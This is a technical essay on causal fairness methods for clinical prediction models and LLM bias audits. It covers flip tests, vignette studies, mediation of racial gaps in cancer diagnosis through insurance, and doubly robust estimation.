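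### Counterfactual fairness

Some researchers avoid separating paths by ruling out all of them. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if, for any individual, its distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To check this, the analyst uses the person's record to infer the background factors that the group does not affect, changes the group in the causal model, and recomputes everything the group affects, including the prediction.

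A model that uses only variables the group does not affect always passes. In the invented example, age is the only such input, and a readmission score based on age alone would be of little use. Kusner and colleagues therefore also allow estimates of the background factors. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, while members of one race also tend to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive. An insurer that predicts accidents from car color alone will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs makes the prediction fair, because the insurer can then subtract the part of the preference for red that is due to race. Leaving out the protected attribute can therefore make a model less fair.

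The correction works because red cars do not cause accidents, but severe illness does cause readmissions, so the same correction would penalize sick patients, as would removing insurance's effect on severity. In the invented example, subtracting 5.3 points from everyone in group B would cancel the average causal effect of group membership, although it might still not satisfy the definition for each individual. It would also leave patients in group B 3.3 points below patients in group A with the same age, insurance and illness.

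Plečko and Bareinboim raise three other objections. A model can pass if its direct and indirect effects cancel out, even when both are large. The definition also ignores spurious effects, so it would miss the −3.2 points due to age. And it applies to individuals, so it may be impossible to check with data on groups. They show this with two causal models of salaries that have the same graph and generate identical data. Gender affects salary directly and also through performance, and on average the two effects cancel. In one model they cancel for each employee, so nobody's salary would change if their gender were different. In the other, someone who performs above the average for their gender would have performed equally far below the average for the other gender if they had belonged to it, so almost everyone's salary would change. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness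 Assessment* (2025) addresses this kind of problem by bounding such quantities instead of estimating a single value.

*Path-specific fairness* forbids only the paths that someone has judged unfair. Nabi and Shpitser's rule is one version. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) credits the idea to Chiappa and says it differs in letting institutions choose which paths to accept. Kusner and colleagues offer their own version for cases like university admissions, where women may apply to more competitive courses. If the university accepts the choice of course as the applicant's own, the analyst holds the course fixed and asks whether gender would change the decision in any other way.

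For most medical models this is the better standard, since it lets a hospital respond to illness whatever its cause. But a hospital that forbids only the direct effect of insurance on the score has to measure that effect separately from the effect through illness, which the recanting witness problem makes hard.

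## What changing the recorded race or sex can show

The direct effect of the group label on a model's score is easy to measure, but separating the routes through insurance is hard. In a *flip test*, the analyst changes only each patient's recorded group, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Researchers test chatbots in a similar way, by changing a few words in a case description. The test takes little effort and needs no causal graph, but people often draw conclusions that the result can't support.

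### Flipping the label in the invented example

In the invented example, the test detects the direct effect of 2.0 points but not the 3.3-point effect that operates through insurance, because each patient's coverage and illness stay as recorded.

The flip test always returns zero for a model without a group field, because there is nothing to change. Suppose the hospital deletes the group label and refits a linear model to the same patients, and the original formula gives their true risks. The points for being on Medicaid or uninsured rise from 5 to about 5.6, and the points for being older fall from 10 to about 9.6, because insurance and age partly stand in for the missing label. The gap between the groups shrinks to about 0.4 points, but insurance now contributes about 3.5 points to it, slightly more than before, and age offsets most of that contribution.

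Running the test in both directions is useful because the results differ if group and insurance interact (4.0 and 7.0 points in the invented example with interaction). Some flipped records will describe patients who could not exist, such as a woman with prostate cancer, and the model's output for them means little.

### A test on emergency waiting times

In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) used a flip test to assess what they called counterfactual fairness. They studied 173,856 visits to a Texas hospital's emergency department. All the patients were at the middle of five urgency levels, and 48% waited at least 30 minutes for a room. A model made of many decision trees predicted these long waits from age, sex, race, language, insurance, crowding, mode of arrival and several other inputs.

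The model failed to predict 24% of long waits among men and 18% among women. This false negative rate was 24% for White patients and 15% for Hispanic patients, and 23% for insured patients and 17% for uninsured patients. In separate tests, the researchers then changed the records to list women as men, Black and Hispanic patients as White, and uninsured patients as insured. After each change, the model's accuracy was 75% and its false negative rate was 21%. The researchers describe the false negative rates as improved, but the model had the same accuracy and false negative rate across all patients combined before any change.

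The test showed that the model's overall accuracy hardly depends on the recorded sex, race or insurance, but not how many predictions changed. If changing the recorded sex made 500 correct predictions wrong and 500 wrong predictions correct, accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy is also an odd measure here, because when a woman's recorded sex is changed to male, the new prediction is still compared with the time she waited as a woman. Comparing each patient's predictions before and after the change would avoid both problems.

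The test also did not measure counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because that requires recomputing everything the group affects. A Hispanic patient whose record now said "White" could still have Spanish as the recorded language. Changing only the recorded insurance has the same limitation. In the invented example, it would capture only 5 of the 11 points due to coverage.

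At the same level of urgency, 53% of women's visits and 44% of men's involved a long wait. The hospital produced that difference, but testing the prediction model cannot show how.

### Changing a few words in a vignette

Researchers test large language models with *vignettes*, short written descriptions of a patient. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency vignettes. Each vignette had one version without social details and 23 versions with a label such as Black, unhoused or high-income. Each model answered four questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

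GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when patients were labeled as unhoused than when the same patients had no label. Another model's scores for further testing were 7.4% higher for patients labeled as high-income. Labels affected urgency much less. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences, of about 3%.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a larger 2025 version of the study, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers. High-income patients again received more recommendations for advanced imaging. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reported related differences in 136,000 answers about digestive complaints. The odds ratio for recommending a mental health assessment was 1.63 for unhoused Black patients and 1.49 for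 low-income patients.

A more recent audit of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), tested 17 models in 24 configurations and found almost no differences by race or sex. It stated each patient's race and sex outright or signalled them with names such as Greg Baker and Lakisha Washington, then compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. On 50 clinician-written cases, the audit could rule out a difference of more than 0.25 points in rated pain on a 0–10 scale in 237 of 238 comparisons.

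The estimates for opioids are less precise, and in the first part of the study a difference of about 20 percentage points remained possible. The choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on that choice, the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

These findings are compatible with those of Omar and colleagues. Young and Matthews did not vary housing or income, and they asked about pain, whereas the largest differences in the earlier study concerned mental health. They also tested newer models, although the proprietary ones were small, inexpensive versions from 2025.

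### Chance, wording and small samples

A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical model gave different decisions in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% of pairs for decisions about controlled substances. If changing a patient's race altered 9% of that model's answers, the change in race might have had no effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic prefix changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers by chance. Chance changes tend to cancel out, however, so a consistent shift toward less treatment is evidence of an effect even if few answers change.

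Some changes in a model's answer come from wording. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage with 9,346 pairs of vignettes, includes a control that replaces a patient's name with another associated with the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. The patient's group stays the same, so it cannot explain any change in the answer.

A finding of no significant difference can also mean only that the sample was small. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, collected 960 answers to 60 vignettes. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for White patients.

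Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, show why researchers should compare labels with one another and not only with an unlabeled case. They asked ten open-source models to assign a level of urgency to children in 352 real emergency cases, then added one phrase about the child's background to each case. The prompt told the models to ignore such information. (One model was so inconsistent across repeated runs that they dropped it from the later analysis.) For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and for a version that they had trained further on triage cases, the answers moved as follows:

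| Phrase added | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Trained further: less urgent | Trained further: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Housing instability or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Both housing phrases changed about 18% of the original model's answers, but stable housing lowered children's estimated urgency and homelessness raised it. A simple count of changes would miss this difference. Commercial insurance lowered urgency more often than having no insurance did. The further-trained model changed 4.8% of its answers when the phrase was "White" and 4.3% when it was "Non-Hispanic Black". The two labels had nearly the same influence, although comparing either figure with zero would suggest a racial effect.

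### When a different recommendation is justified

Some of these changes may be correct. Aljohani and colleagues hold that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not affect triage unless they alter the severity of illness or the available history. They treat other details as possibly relevant, including a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance warning and concerns about safety at home. The safety concerns led the original Qwen model to raise the urgency of 33% of cases. Raising it could be right for a child with an unexplained injury.

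Whether a label is relevant also depends on the decision. Lack of insurance does not change how soon a doctor should see a child who is struggling to breathe, but it may change the plan for going home, because the family may be unable to afford a prescription. Insurance is less clearly relevant to transfers. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one suggested more transfers for uninsured patients. A transfer would address a real obstacle if the new hospital offered free treatment, but not if the aim was to avoid an unpaid bill.

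Income is a poor reason to recommend more CT or MRI scans, because it does not affect what a scan would find. Mental health assessments are harder to judge. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so labeling a patient as homeless adds some information, but it is a weak reason to assess someone who came in with a sprained ankle. Accounts of the larger Omar study differ on what its headline figure means. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that models recommended these assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* instead describes the figure as a comparison with other groups. Only a comparison with clinical need would show that the recommendations were unjustified, and it requires someone to judge what each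 patient needed.

Adding the same facts about access to both versions of the vignette can separate bias from a reasonable response to poor access. If both patients can afford the medicine and have somewhere to stay, but the recommendations still differ, access to medicine and housing cannot explain the difference.

Changing one detail at a time also helps identify which detail affects a model's answers. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, compared a male banker from Texas with an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes who had the same seizures. Six models correctly diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of answers about the banker and 13% of answers about the woman. The gap is alarming, but sex, origin, occupation and dress all changed together, so nobody can tell which caused it.

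A model could pass every such test by ignoring whatever the researchers add. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this by adding clinical findings that should raise urgency, such as severe pain, and confirmed that their further-trained model still responded to them.

### Changing a patient's group in an X-ray

An X-ray has no race field to change, although models can often detect a patient's race from the image. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) therefore generate *counterfactual images*. Their software compresses an X-ray into a set of numbers and adjusts those numbers until they contain as little information as possible about the patient's recorded race or sex. It then rebuilds the image once for each value of race or sex. The researchers use a statistical test to check whether the diagnostic model's predictions depend on which value the software used.

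On synthetic data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models but also 22.0% of fair ones, so a flag justifies investigation but does not establish bias. The method also assumes that everything else in the image is independent of the attribute. If heart failure is more common in one group, an enlarged heart helps to predict the group, and removing information about the group may also remove signs of the disease. The new image could then differ from the original in signs of disease, and a good diagnostic model should respond to that difference.

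### Whether race can be a cause

Flip tests change a patient's recorded race or sex, whereas the indirect effects in the standard fairness model require imagining that the patient belonged to another group. Some statisticians and philosophers object that imagining this makes no sense for race. An analyst can accept some premises of their argument without accepting all of them.

Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), defined a causal effect as the difference between what would happen to the same unit, such as a patient, under two treatments. By this definition, a cause must be something the patient could have received or not received, which Holland summed up as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a patient a different race, so under Holland's rule race is an attribute, not a cause.

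Many researchers reject Holland's rule, since the moon causes tides although nobody can move it. But the rule does show that "the effect of race" is ambiguous. It could mean the effect of being born into another racial group, which would involve different parents and a different childhood, or the effect of having another race on an admission form, which would change very little else.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* that race is a social category that partly consists of the facts analysts usually hold fixed, such as where people live and how institutions treat them. On this account, comparing two people who are alike in all these respects removes much of what race is, so it does not isolate race.

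In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this reasoning to causal graphs. An arrow from sex to another variable implies that the two are separate. If the variable is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, the arrow is a mistake, like saying that being unmarried causes a man to be a bachelor. Splitting the effect of sex into direct and indirect parts would then have no clear meaning.

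In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart (2021) add that anyone who imagines a person as a different race has to state what race is and which other facts would stay the same. Neither can be determined from patient records.

The claim that race consists partly of social facts is more convincing for groups than for individuals. In the invented example, half of group B has private insurance, so poor coverage is not what makes someone a member. But a long history of worse coverage could be part of what makes group B a distinct social group. If so, it would be misleading to report that "race itself" adds 2.0 points and insurance adds the other 3.3, as though unequal coverage had nothing to do with race. The numbers would still describe the model and the patients correctly. An analyst can avoid most of the difficulty by attributing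 the 2.0 points to the recorded label instead of to race.

### Questions that do not require changing anyone's race

D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying *perceived* race, because an experimenter can change what a doctor believes about a patient's race but not the race itself. The treatment then occurs at a definite time, when the doctor learns or infers the patient's race. The experimenter may hold fixed everything that happened earlier, including the patient's illness and loss of insurance.

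This describes vignette studies well. They can show that a doctor or a model responds to a label, but not how group membership affected the patient's health before that point. The cue is also imperfect, since a name may suggest social class as well as race. Young and Matthews cite research in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias, and they used at least two names per group for a similar reason.

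In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) instead ask how far a gap would shrink if a mediator, such as income or insurance, had the same distribution in both groups. Race then only defines the groups to compare, and the hypothetical change is to something governments and employers do change. In *Decomposition Analysis to Identify Intervention Targets for Reducing Disparities*, Jackson and VanderWeele (2018) use this idea to divide a disparity into the part that such a change would remove and the part that would remain.

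In the invented example, the gap is 5.3 points after adjusting for age. Equal coverage would remove 3.3 points and leave 2.0. These match the indirect and direct effects because, in this example, illness differs between the groups only through age and insurance. But the 3.3 points here describe the result of changing coverage, which doesn't require imagining a patient with a different race.

The analyst still has to assume that insurance's own effect is unconfounded, meaning that among patients of the same group and age, those with and without private insurance are comparable apart from the consequences of their coverage. If severe illness causes people to lose private insurance, as in the reversed version of the example, equalizing coverage removes only the 1.5 points that insurance adds directly to the score, and 3.8 points remain.

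The answer also depends on how coverage becomes equal. Giving private insurance to more people in group B would lower their scores. Moving uninsured people onto Medicaid would not, even if it helped them see a doctor sooner, because the invented formula puts Medicaid and no insurance in the same category.

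## How much of the racial gap runs through insurance

In the invented example, equal coverage would remove 3.3 points of the difference between the groups. Researchers have tried to estimate similar figures for real patients, most often for cancers diagnosed late. Coverage plausibly matters because it pays for screening and for prompt tests when symptoms appear. These estimates also matter for prediction models, which learn from records that contain the effects of unequal coverage.

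Most of these studies report the *proportion mediated*, the share of the total effect of group membership that passes through the mediator:

Proportion mediated = indirect effect / (direct effect + indirect effect)

In the invented example, this is 3.3 / (2.0 + 3.3), or 62%.

### Late diagnosis of cancer

Naomi Ko and colleagues used SEER, a federal program that collects cancer registry data, to study breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. The ASCO Post's *Are Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Breast Cancer Diagnosis Caused by Health Insurance Coverage?* reports that 20% of women who were uninsured or on Medicaid had locally advanced (stage III) tumors, compared with 11% of women with other insurance.

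Holt, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *Mediation of Racial and Ethnic Inequities in the Diagnosis*, used SEER records for cervical cancer and counted a tumor as advanced if it had spread beyond the cervix. They estimated how race was related to coverage in one regression and how coverage was related to stage in another, then combined the two into an indirect effect. The logic is the same as multiplying the invented example's 30-percentage-point difference in coverage by insurance's 11-point effect.

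Parichoy Pal Choudhury and colleagues applied mediation analysis to ten cancers in the National Cancer Database, according to Healio's *Lack of insurance causes ‘staggering’ disparities in advanced-stage cancer diagnoses* (2024). In *Health insurance and neighborhood poverty as mediators of racial disparities* (2023), Hines, Zhu and colleagues analyzed both mediators together for breast cancer in Florida.

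| Patients | Coverage compared | Share of the Black–White gap in late diagnosis that runs through insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, more than 177,000 women aged 40 to 64 | Medicaid or uninsured, against other insurance | 45% to 47% (range includes other minority groups) |
| Cervical cancer, 23,492 women aged 21 to 64 | Medicaid or uninsured, against private, Medicare or military | 51.3% |
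| Ten cancers, 1,893,026 adults aged 18 to 64 | Uninsured, against private | 4.5% to 29.1%, depending on the cancer |
| Breast cancer, 101,872 Florida women of all adult ages | Medicaid or uninsured, against all other insurance | 17.6% |

(The abstract of the cervical cancer study gives 23,942 women, but its tables add up to 23,492.)

In the ten-cancer study, the share of the gap between Black and White patients that ran through insurance was lowest for cancer of the uterus and highest for head and neck cancer. For the gap between Hispanic and White patients, the share ranged from 13.2% for melanoma to 68.8% for lung cancer. These ranges cover only the cancers for which the researchers found evidence of mediation, which were eight of the ten for Black patients and six for Hispanic patients. Hispanic patients were the most likely to be uninsured, at 20.4%, compared with 11.1% of Black patients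 and 4.5% of White patients.

The Florida study gives the fullest breakdown. After adjustment for age, 25.4% of Black women and 16.0% of White women had advanced breast cancer at diagnosis. Hines and colleagues attributed 17.6% of the gap to insurance, 12.8% to age and 5.3% to neighborhood poverty, which left 64.3% unexplained. The unexplained share could include differences in screening, travel, trust in doctors and quality of care, which the registry didn't record, so it is not a measure of discrimination or biology.

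Insurance explained less of the gap in treatment. About 20% of Black women and 9% of White women in Florida did not have surgery within 120 days of diagnosis. Insurance accounted for 6.8% of that gap and stage at diagnosis for 31.3%, though insurance may account for part of the effect of stage. The role of insurance also looks modest in *Insurance Type and Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among US Women*. Black women's odds of having used the therapy were 0.68 times those of White women, and adding insurance to the model raised this ratio only to 0.72.

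### When the share exceeds 100%

The proportion mediated is easy to misread, partly because researchers divide by different totals. The 62% in the invented example is 3.3 points as a share of the 5.3-point effect of group membership. Dividing the same 3.3 points by the 2.1-point gap in average scores gives 157%. That share exceeds 100% because group B's younger age offsets much of insurance's effect. Hines and colleagues also divided by a total that includes the part due to age. Without that part, their 17.6% would be about 20%.

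Leaving age out of the total does not help if the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the invented formula subtracted points for group B instead of adding 2:

| Points for the group B label (invented example) | Effect through insurance | Total effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 62% |
| −2.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 254% |
| −3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | Undefined |
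| −4.0 | 3.3 | −0.7 | −471% |

Insurance has the same effect in every row. For this reason, the mediation analysis package *manymome* calculates the proportion mediated only if all the effects have the same sign.

Something similar probably happened in the cervical cancer data. Hispanic women's odds of a late diagnosis were 1.13 times those of White women after adjustment for age, year and tumor type. When Holt and colleagues also adjusted for insurance and neighborhood socioeconomic status, the odds ratio fell to 0.93. A direct effect below 1 and an indirect effect above 1 should not give a proportion mediated between 0% and 100%, but they report 55.1%.

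The raw percentages, though not adjusted for age, also suggest that "about half" is a poor description of insurance's share of the gap for either group. Late diagnosis was 16.8 percentage points more common among women who were uninsured or on Medicaid than among other women, and being uninsured or on Medicaid was 26.9 points more common among Hispanic women than White women. Multiplying the two predicts a gap of about 4.5 points, but the actual gap was 1.7. The same rough calculation for Black women gives 3.6 points of an 11.6-point gap, or 31%. The two reported shares are nearly equal, although the gap for Black women is almost seven times as large as the gap for Hispanic women.

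The study's confidence intervals are also suspiciously narrow. For the 187 American Indian or Alaska Native women, the interval for the proportion mediated runs from 51.9% to 53.2%. But the interval for the disparity's odds ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.65, which includes 1, so the data do not establish that there was a disparity to mediate.

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that more than a third reported a proportion mediated. According to the review, this figure is unstable with fewer than 500 participants and can be large even when the effects are too small to matter. In these cases, the review suggests reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval instead. This is good advice for hospital audits too, because an indirect effect such as "3.3 points through insurance" means the same thing whatever the other effects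 are.

### Why the estimates differ

Ko's study attributed 45% of the gap to insurance and the Florida study attributed 17.6%, although both examined the same cancer and the same broad insurance categories. Hines and colleagues tested whether age and cancer stage explained the difference between the estimates by restricting the Florida data to women aged 40 to 64 with stages I to III, as in Ko's study. Their estimate rose only to 19.3%.

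Ko's study also had only one mediator, while the Florida study had two. If a model omits neighborhood poverty, its estimate for insurance can include the effect of poverty. But insurance and neighborhood poverty together accounted for only 22.8% of the Florida gap, so the omission cannot explain most of the discrepancy either. The discrepancy may come from differences in the populations or the statistical methods, and Hines and colleagues say it needs further study.

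How studies group insurance types matters in other comparisons too. The ten-cancer study excluded Medicaid patients. In the cervical cancer study, four times as many women had Medicaid as had no insurance. Without Medicaid patients, Black and White patients in the ten-cancer study differed by only 6.6 percentage points in coverage, compared with 21 points in the cervical cancer study. That should lower the estimated share of the racial gap that runs through insurance, although Holt and colleagues report similar proportions when they exclude Medicaid patients from their data.

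The difference between having Medicaid and having no insurance can depend on age. *Cancer stage at diagnosis* compared civilians who had colon cancer with patients in the military's cancer registry. At ages 50 to 64, the odds of a late diagnosis were about 1.65 times as high for both Medicaid and uninsured patients as for military patients. At 65 and over, they were 1.54 times as high for uninsured patients but only 1.13 times as high for Medicaid patients, and the Medicaid difference could be due to chance. Merging the two categories therefore combines patients with similar odds in the younger group but different odds in the older one. Medicare also makes it harder to compare age groups. In Florida, insurance explained more of the racial gap among women under 65 than among older women.

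Insurance and late diagnosis may also have common causes. In *Association of Neighborhood Deprivation with Stage at Diagnosis and Treatment Delay*, the odds of advanced breast cancer were 1.48 times as high for women in the most deprived parts of Philadelphia as for women in the least deprived parts. A woman in a deprived area may be more likely to have Medicaid and may also have more trouble reaching a clinic. If a study does not adjust for area, its estimate of the effect of insurance will include some of the effect of difficulty reaching a clinic. Holt and colleagues and Hines and colleagues had neighborhood measures but not each woman's income, so some of this bias probably remains in their results.

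Errors in the insurance field usually make insurance look less important than it is. *Accuracy of Cancer Registry Primary Payer Information and Implications for Policy Research* (2024) checked SEER's insurance field against federal enrollment records for 896,031 adults under 65. Each source listed about 10% of patients under Medicaid, but often not the same patients. Only 65.3% of the patients the registry listed under Medicaid were enrolled in it, and the registry missed 52.0% of enrolled patients.

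### Enrollment in Medicaid after diagnosis

Mediation studies assume that coverage affects cancer stage, but a cancer diagnosis can also change a person's coverage. Some states let uninsured women with breast or cervical cancer join Medicaid for treatment, and some let people qualify once medical bills have used up enough of their income.

Benavidez, Self and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Medicaid Enrollment Timing on Tumor Stage at Diagnosis and Survival*, linked SEER to Medicaid enrollment records for patients under 65. Between 42% and 47% of the Medicaid patients, depending on the cancer, had joined only in the month of diagnosis or during the following year. The odds of a late-stage diagnosis, relative to patients who were not on Medicaid, were:

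| Cancer | Joined Medicaid before diagnosis | Joined at or after diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 2.05 | 3.41 |
| Colorectal | 1.43 | 3.78 |
| Lung | 0.99 | 1.87 |

For lung cancer, patients who already had Medicaid were no more likely than others to have late-stage disease. A study that grouped them with patients who enrolled too late for Medicaid to have affected the stage would still find an association between Medicaid and late diagnosis, but it would come entirely from the late enrollees. Benavidez and colleagues could not tell which late enrollees had been ineligible earlier and which had been eligible but not enrolled. Their comparison group also includes uninsured people, which probably makes Medicaid look better than it would in a comparison with private insurance alone.

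Registries generally cannot separate these patients because they collect insurance information only after diagnosis, as *Health insurance coverage among incident cancer cases from population-based cancer registries* explains. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Cancer Representation in Claims Data*, 3,277 young patients on Medicaid qualified when researchers required a year of continuous coverage starting in the month of diagnosis, but only 2,273 did when coverage had to start two months earlier. The number of privately insured patients fell much less, from 2,635 to 2,434.

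How late enrollment affects a mediation study depends on what coverage the patients had before. Moving from no insurance to Medicaid makes no difference in the studies of breast and cervical cancer, because they put both in one category. Holt and colleagues merged them partly for this reason. But the move does matter when a study compares Medicaid with no insurance. *Associations of Socioeconomic Status, Public vs Private Insurance, and Race/Ethnicity*, a study of sarcoma, found that Medicaid patients had a risk of metastasis similar to or higher than that of uninsured patients, and suggests that late enrollment may be why.

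Merging Medicaid and uninsured patients into one category does not help with patients who lost private insurance because of their cancer. These patients are still counted as "Medicaid or uninsured." If advanced cancer is more likely than early cancer to make people lose their jobs, the study will overstate the effect of insurance on stage. To rule this out, researchers need data on coverage from well before diagnosis, when screening could still have found the tumor early.

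### Health spending

In *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, Ou, He and colleagues (2026) studied healthcare spending among 20,789 adults in 2009 and 19,508 in 2016, using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. They ordered four mediators: socioeconomic status (income, education and employment), insurance, health behavior, and health status. For each one, they asked how spending in the lower-spending group would change if the mediator's distribution matched that of the higher-spending group, among people with the same background and earlier mediators. Later mediators could respond to the change. Like VanderWeele and Robinson's approach, this does not require imagining a change in anyone's race.

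The results are ratios of typical spending, computed from average logarithms so that a few very large bills do not dominate. People with no spending count as having spent one dollar, so the ratios depend heavily on whether people got any care.

| Ratio | White to Black, 2009 | White to Black, 2016 | White to Hispanic, 2009 | White to Hispanic, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total difference | 1.901 | 2.084 | 3.705 | 3.371 |
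| Socioeconomic status | 1.045 | 1.066 | 1.207 | 1.280 |
| Insurance | 1.011 | 0.995 | 1.265 | 1.245 |
| Health behavior | 0.984 | 0.997 | 1.031 | 1.024 |
| Health status | 1.014 | 1.061 | 1.274 | 1.378 |
| Not through these mediators | 1.772 | 1.768 | 2.071 | 1.830 |

Giving Hispanic adults the coverage of White adults with the same income, education and employment would have raised their typical spending by 26.5% in 2009 and 24.5% in 2016. For Black adults, the estimated change was close to zero in both years. (The rows do not multiply to the total, because each changes one mediator and leaves the others alone.)

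Insurance may still matter for Black adults despite this result. Ou and colleagues counted anyone with public or private coverage as insured, so moving from Medicaid to a private plan would not change a person's insurance status in the analysis. They also placed insurance after socioeconomic status in the assumed order. If Black adults lack coverage because they have lower incomes, the effect appears in the socioeconomic row. The data cannot confirm this order, although the main conclusions held when the researchers reversed the order of health behavior and health status.

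The health status row shows that Hispanic adults would spend more if they had White adults' recorded health. This is surprising because sicker people usually spend more, so a group with worse health should spend less if its health improved. Ou and colleagues suggest that White adults may have more diagnosed disease because they have better access to screening. If so, part of what looks like clinical need in the data is also a result of access.

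Spending depends on prices as well as the amount of care. *Payments to Physician Practices and Incentives to Serve Different Racial and Ethnic* found that doctors received 5.1% less for visits by uninsured Black patients than for similar visits by uninsured White patients. Traditional Medicare, which standardizes its fees, had no such gap. A model that predicts cost will learn these payment differences along with differences in illness.

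### Applying these figures to a model

The cancer and spending studies give a hospital good reason to check whether insurance carries group differences into its model, but they do not show how much of the gap in the model's scores comes from its insurance input. Ko's 45%, for example, concerns how breast cancer reaches an advanced stage. In a model that predicts survival from stage and insurance, much of insurance's influence would come through stage, just as 1.8 of the 3.3 points in the invented example come through severe illness. The influence through stage would remain even if the model had no insurance input.

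A large proportion mediated also does not settle whether the model should use insurance, since that depends on which differences count as clinical need and what the score is for. Nor do the figures show what would happen if the hospital deleted insurance from the model. Suppose the original formula in the invented example gives patients' true risks. If the hospital deletes insurance and refits a linear model, the gap stays at 2.1 points, because the points for the group B label rise from 2.0 to about 3.4 to make up for the missing input. If it also deletes the group label, group B's average score is about 1.1 points below group A's, although its true risk is 2.1 points higher. Group B would then get less follow-up care than its risk warrants.

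## Estimating the effects in the records and in the model

The effects in the invented example come from known formulas. With real patients, an analyst has to estimate each average in the decomposition from records, which may include few people with a given combination of age, insurance and illness. The analyst also has to estimate the effects on both the patients' actual outcomes and the model's output, to find out which differences are already in the outcomes and which the model adds.

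### Outcome models, weights and their combination

An *outcome model* predicts the outcome from the group label and the other variables. To estimate what group A's average would be with group B's label, the analyst changes the label in every group A record, runs the outcome model and averages the predictions. If the outcome model omits an important interaction, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many patients there are.

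*Weighting* counts some real patients from group B more than others so that group B resembles group A. In the invented example, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are older, so each older patient in group B counts twice and each younger one counts 0.75 times. Group B's weighted average score is then 21.9%, the average that group A's patients would have with group B's label, insurance and illness. With many variables, the weights have to come from a model that predicts each patient's group, and mistakes in that model distort the result.

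A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

Estimate = average prediction for group A's patients under label B + weighted average of (actual outcome − prediction) in group B

Suppose the outcome model ignores age and predicts 18.7% for everyone in group B, when the correct estimate is 21.9%. Group B's true averages are 31.5% for older patients and 15.5% for younger ones, so the errors (true minus predicted) are +12.8 and −3.2 points. Weighted to group A's ages, they average 0.4 × 12.8 − 0.6 × 3.2 = 3.2 points, and adding this to 18.7% gives 21.9%. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero at every age, so the weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore reliable if either the outcome model or the weights are right.

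Doubly robust estimates also give better confidence intervals when their two parts are machine learning models. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed 90% intervals on simulated data with known true values. As the samples grew, the doubly robust intervals came to contain the true value about 90% of the time, while intervals from outcome models alone did not.

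Not every formula that combines the two parts has this protection. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, estimate the direct effect as:

Direct effect = average over all patients of [f(B, w, z) − f(A, w, z)] × P(A | w, z) / P(A)

Here f is the outcome model, and the last fraction weights the whole sample to resemble group A. This formula works only if both f and the weights are correct.

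No estimator can correct a wrong causal graph. In the heart failure records that Nagesh and colleagues analyzed, the estimated effect of ejection fraction on death was 3.59% under the expert's graph and 2.41% under a learned one.

### Checking overlap

The weights also show whether the two groups are comparable at all. To isolate the label's effect in the invented example, the analyst has to match group B to group A on age, insurance and illness. (Illness needs no extra weight, because it is equally common in both groups at a given age and coverage.)

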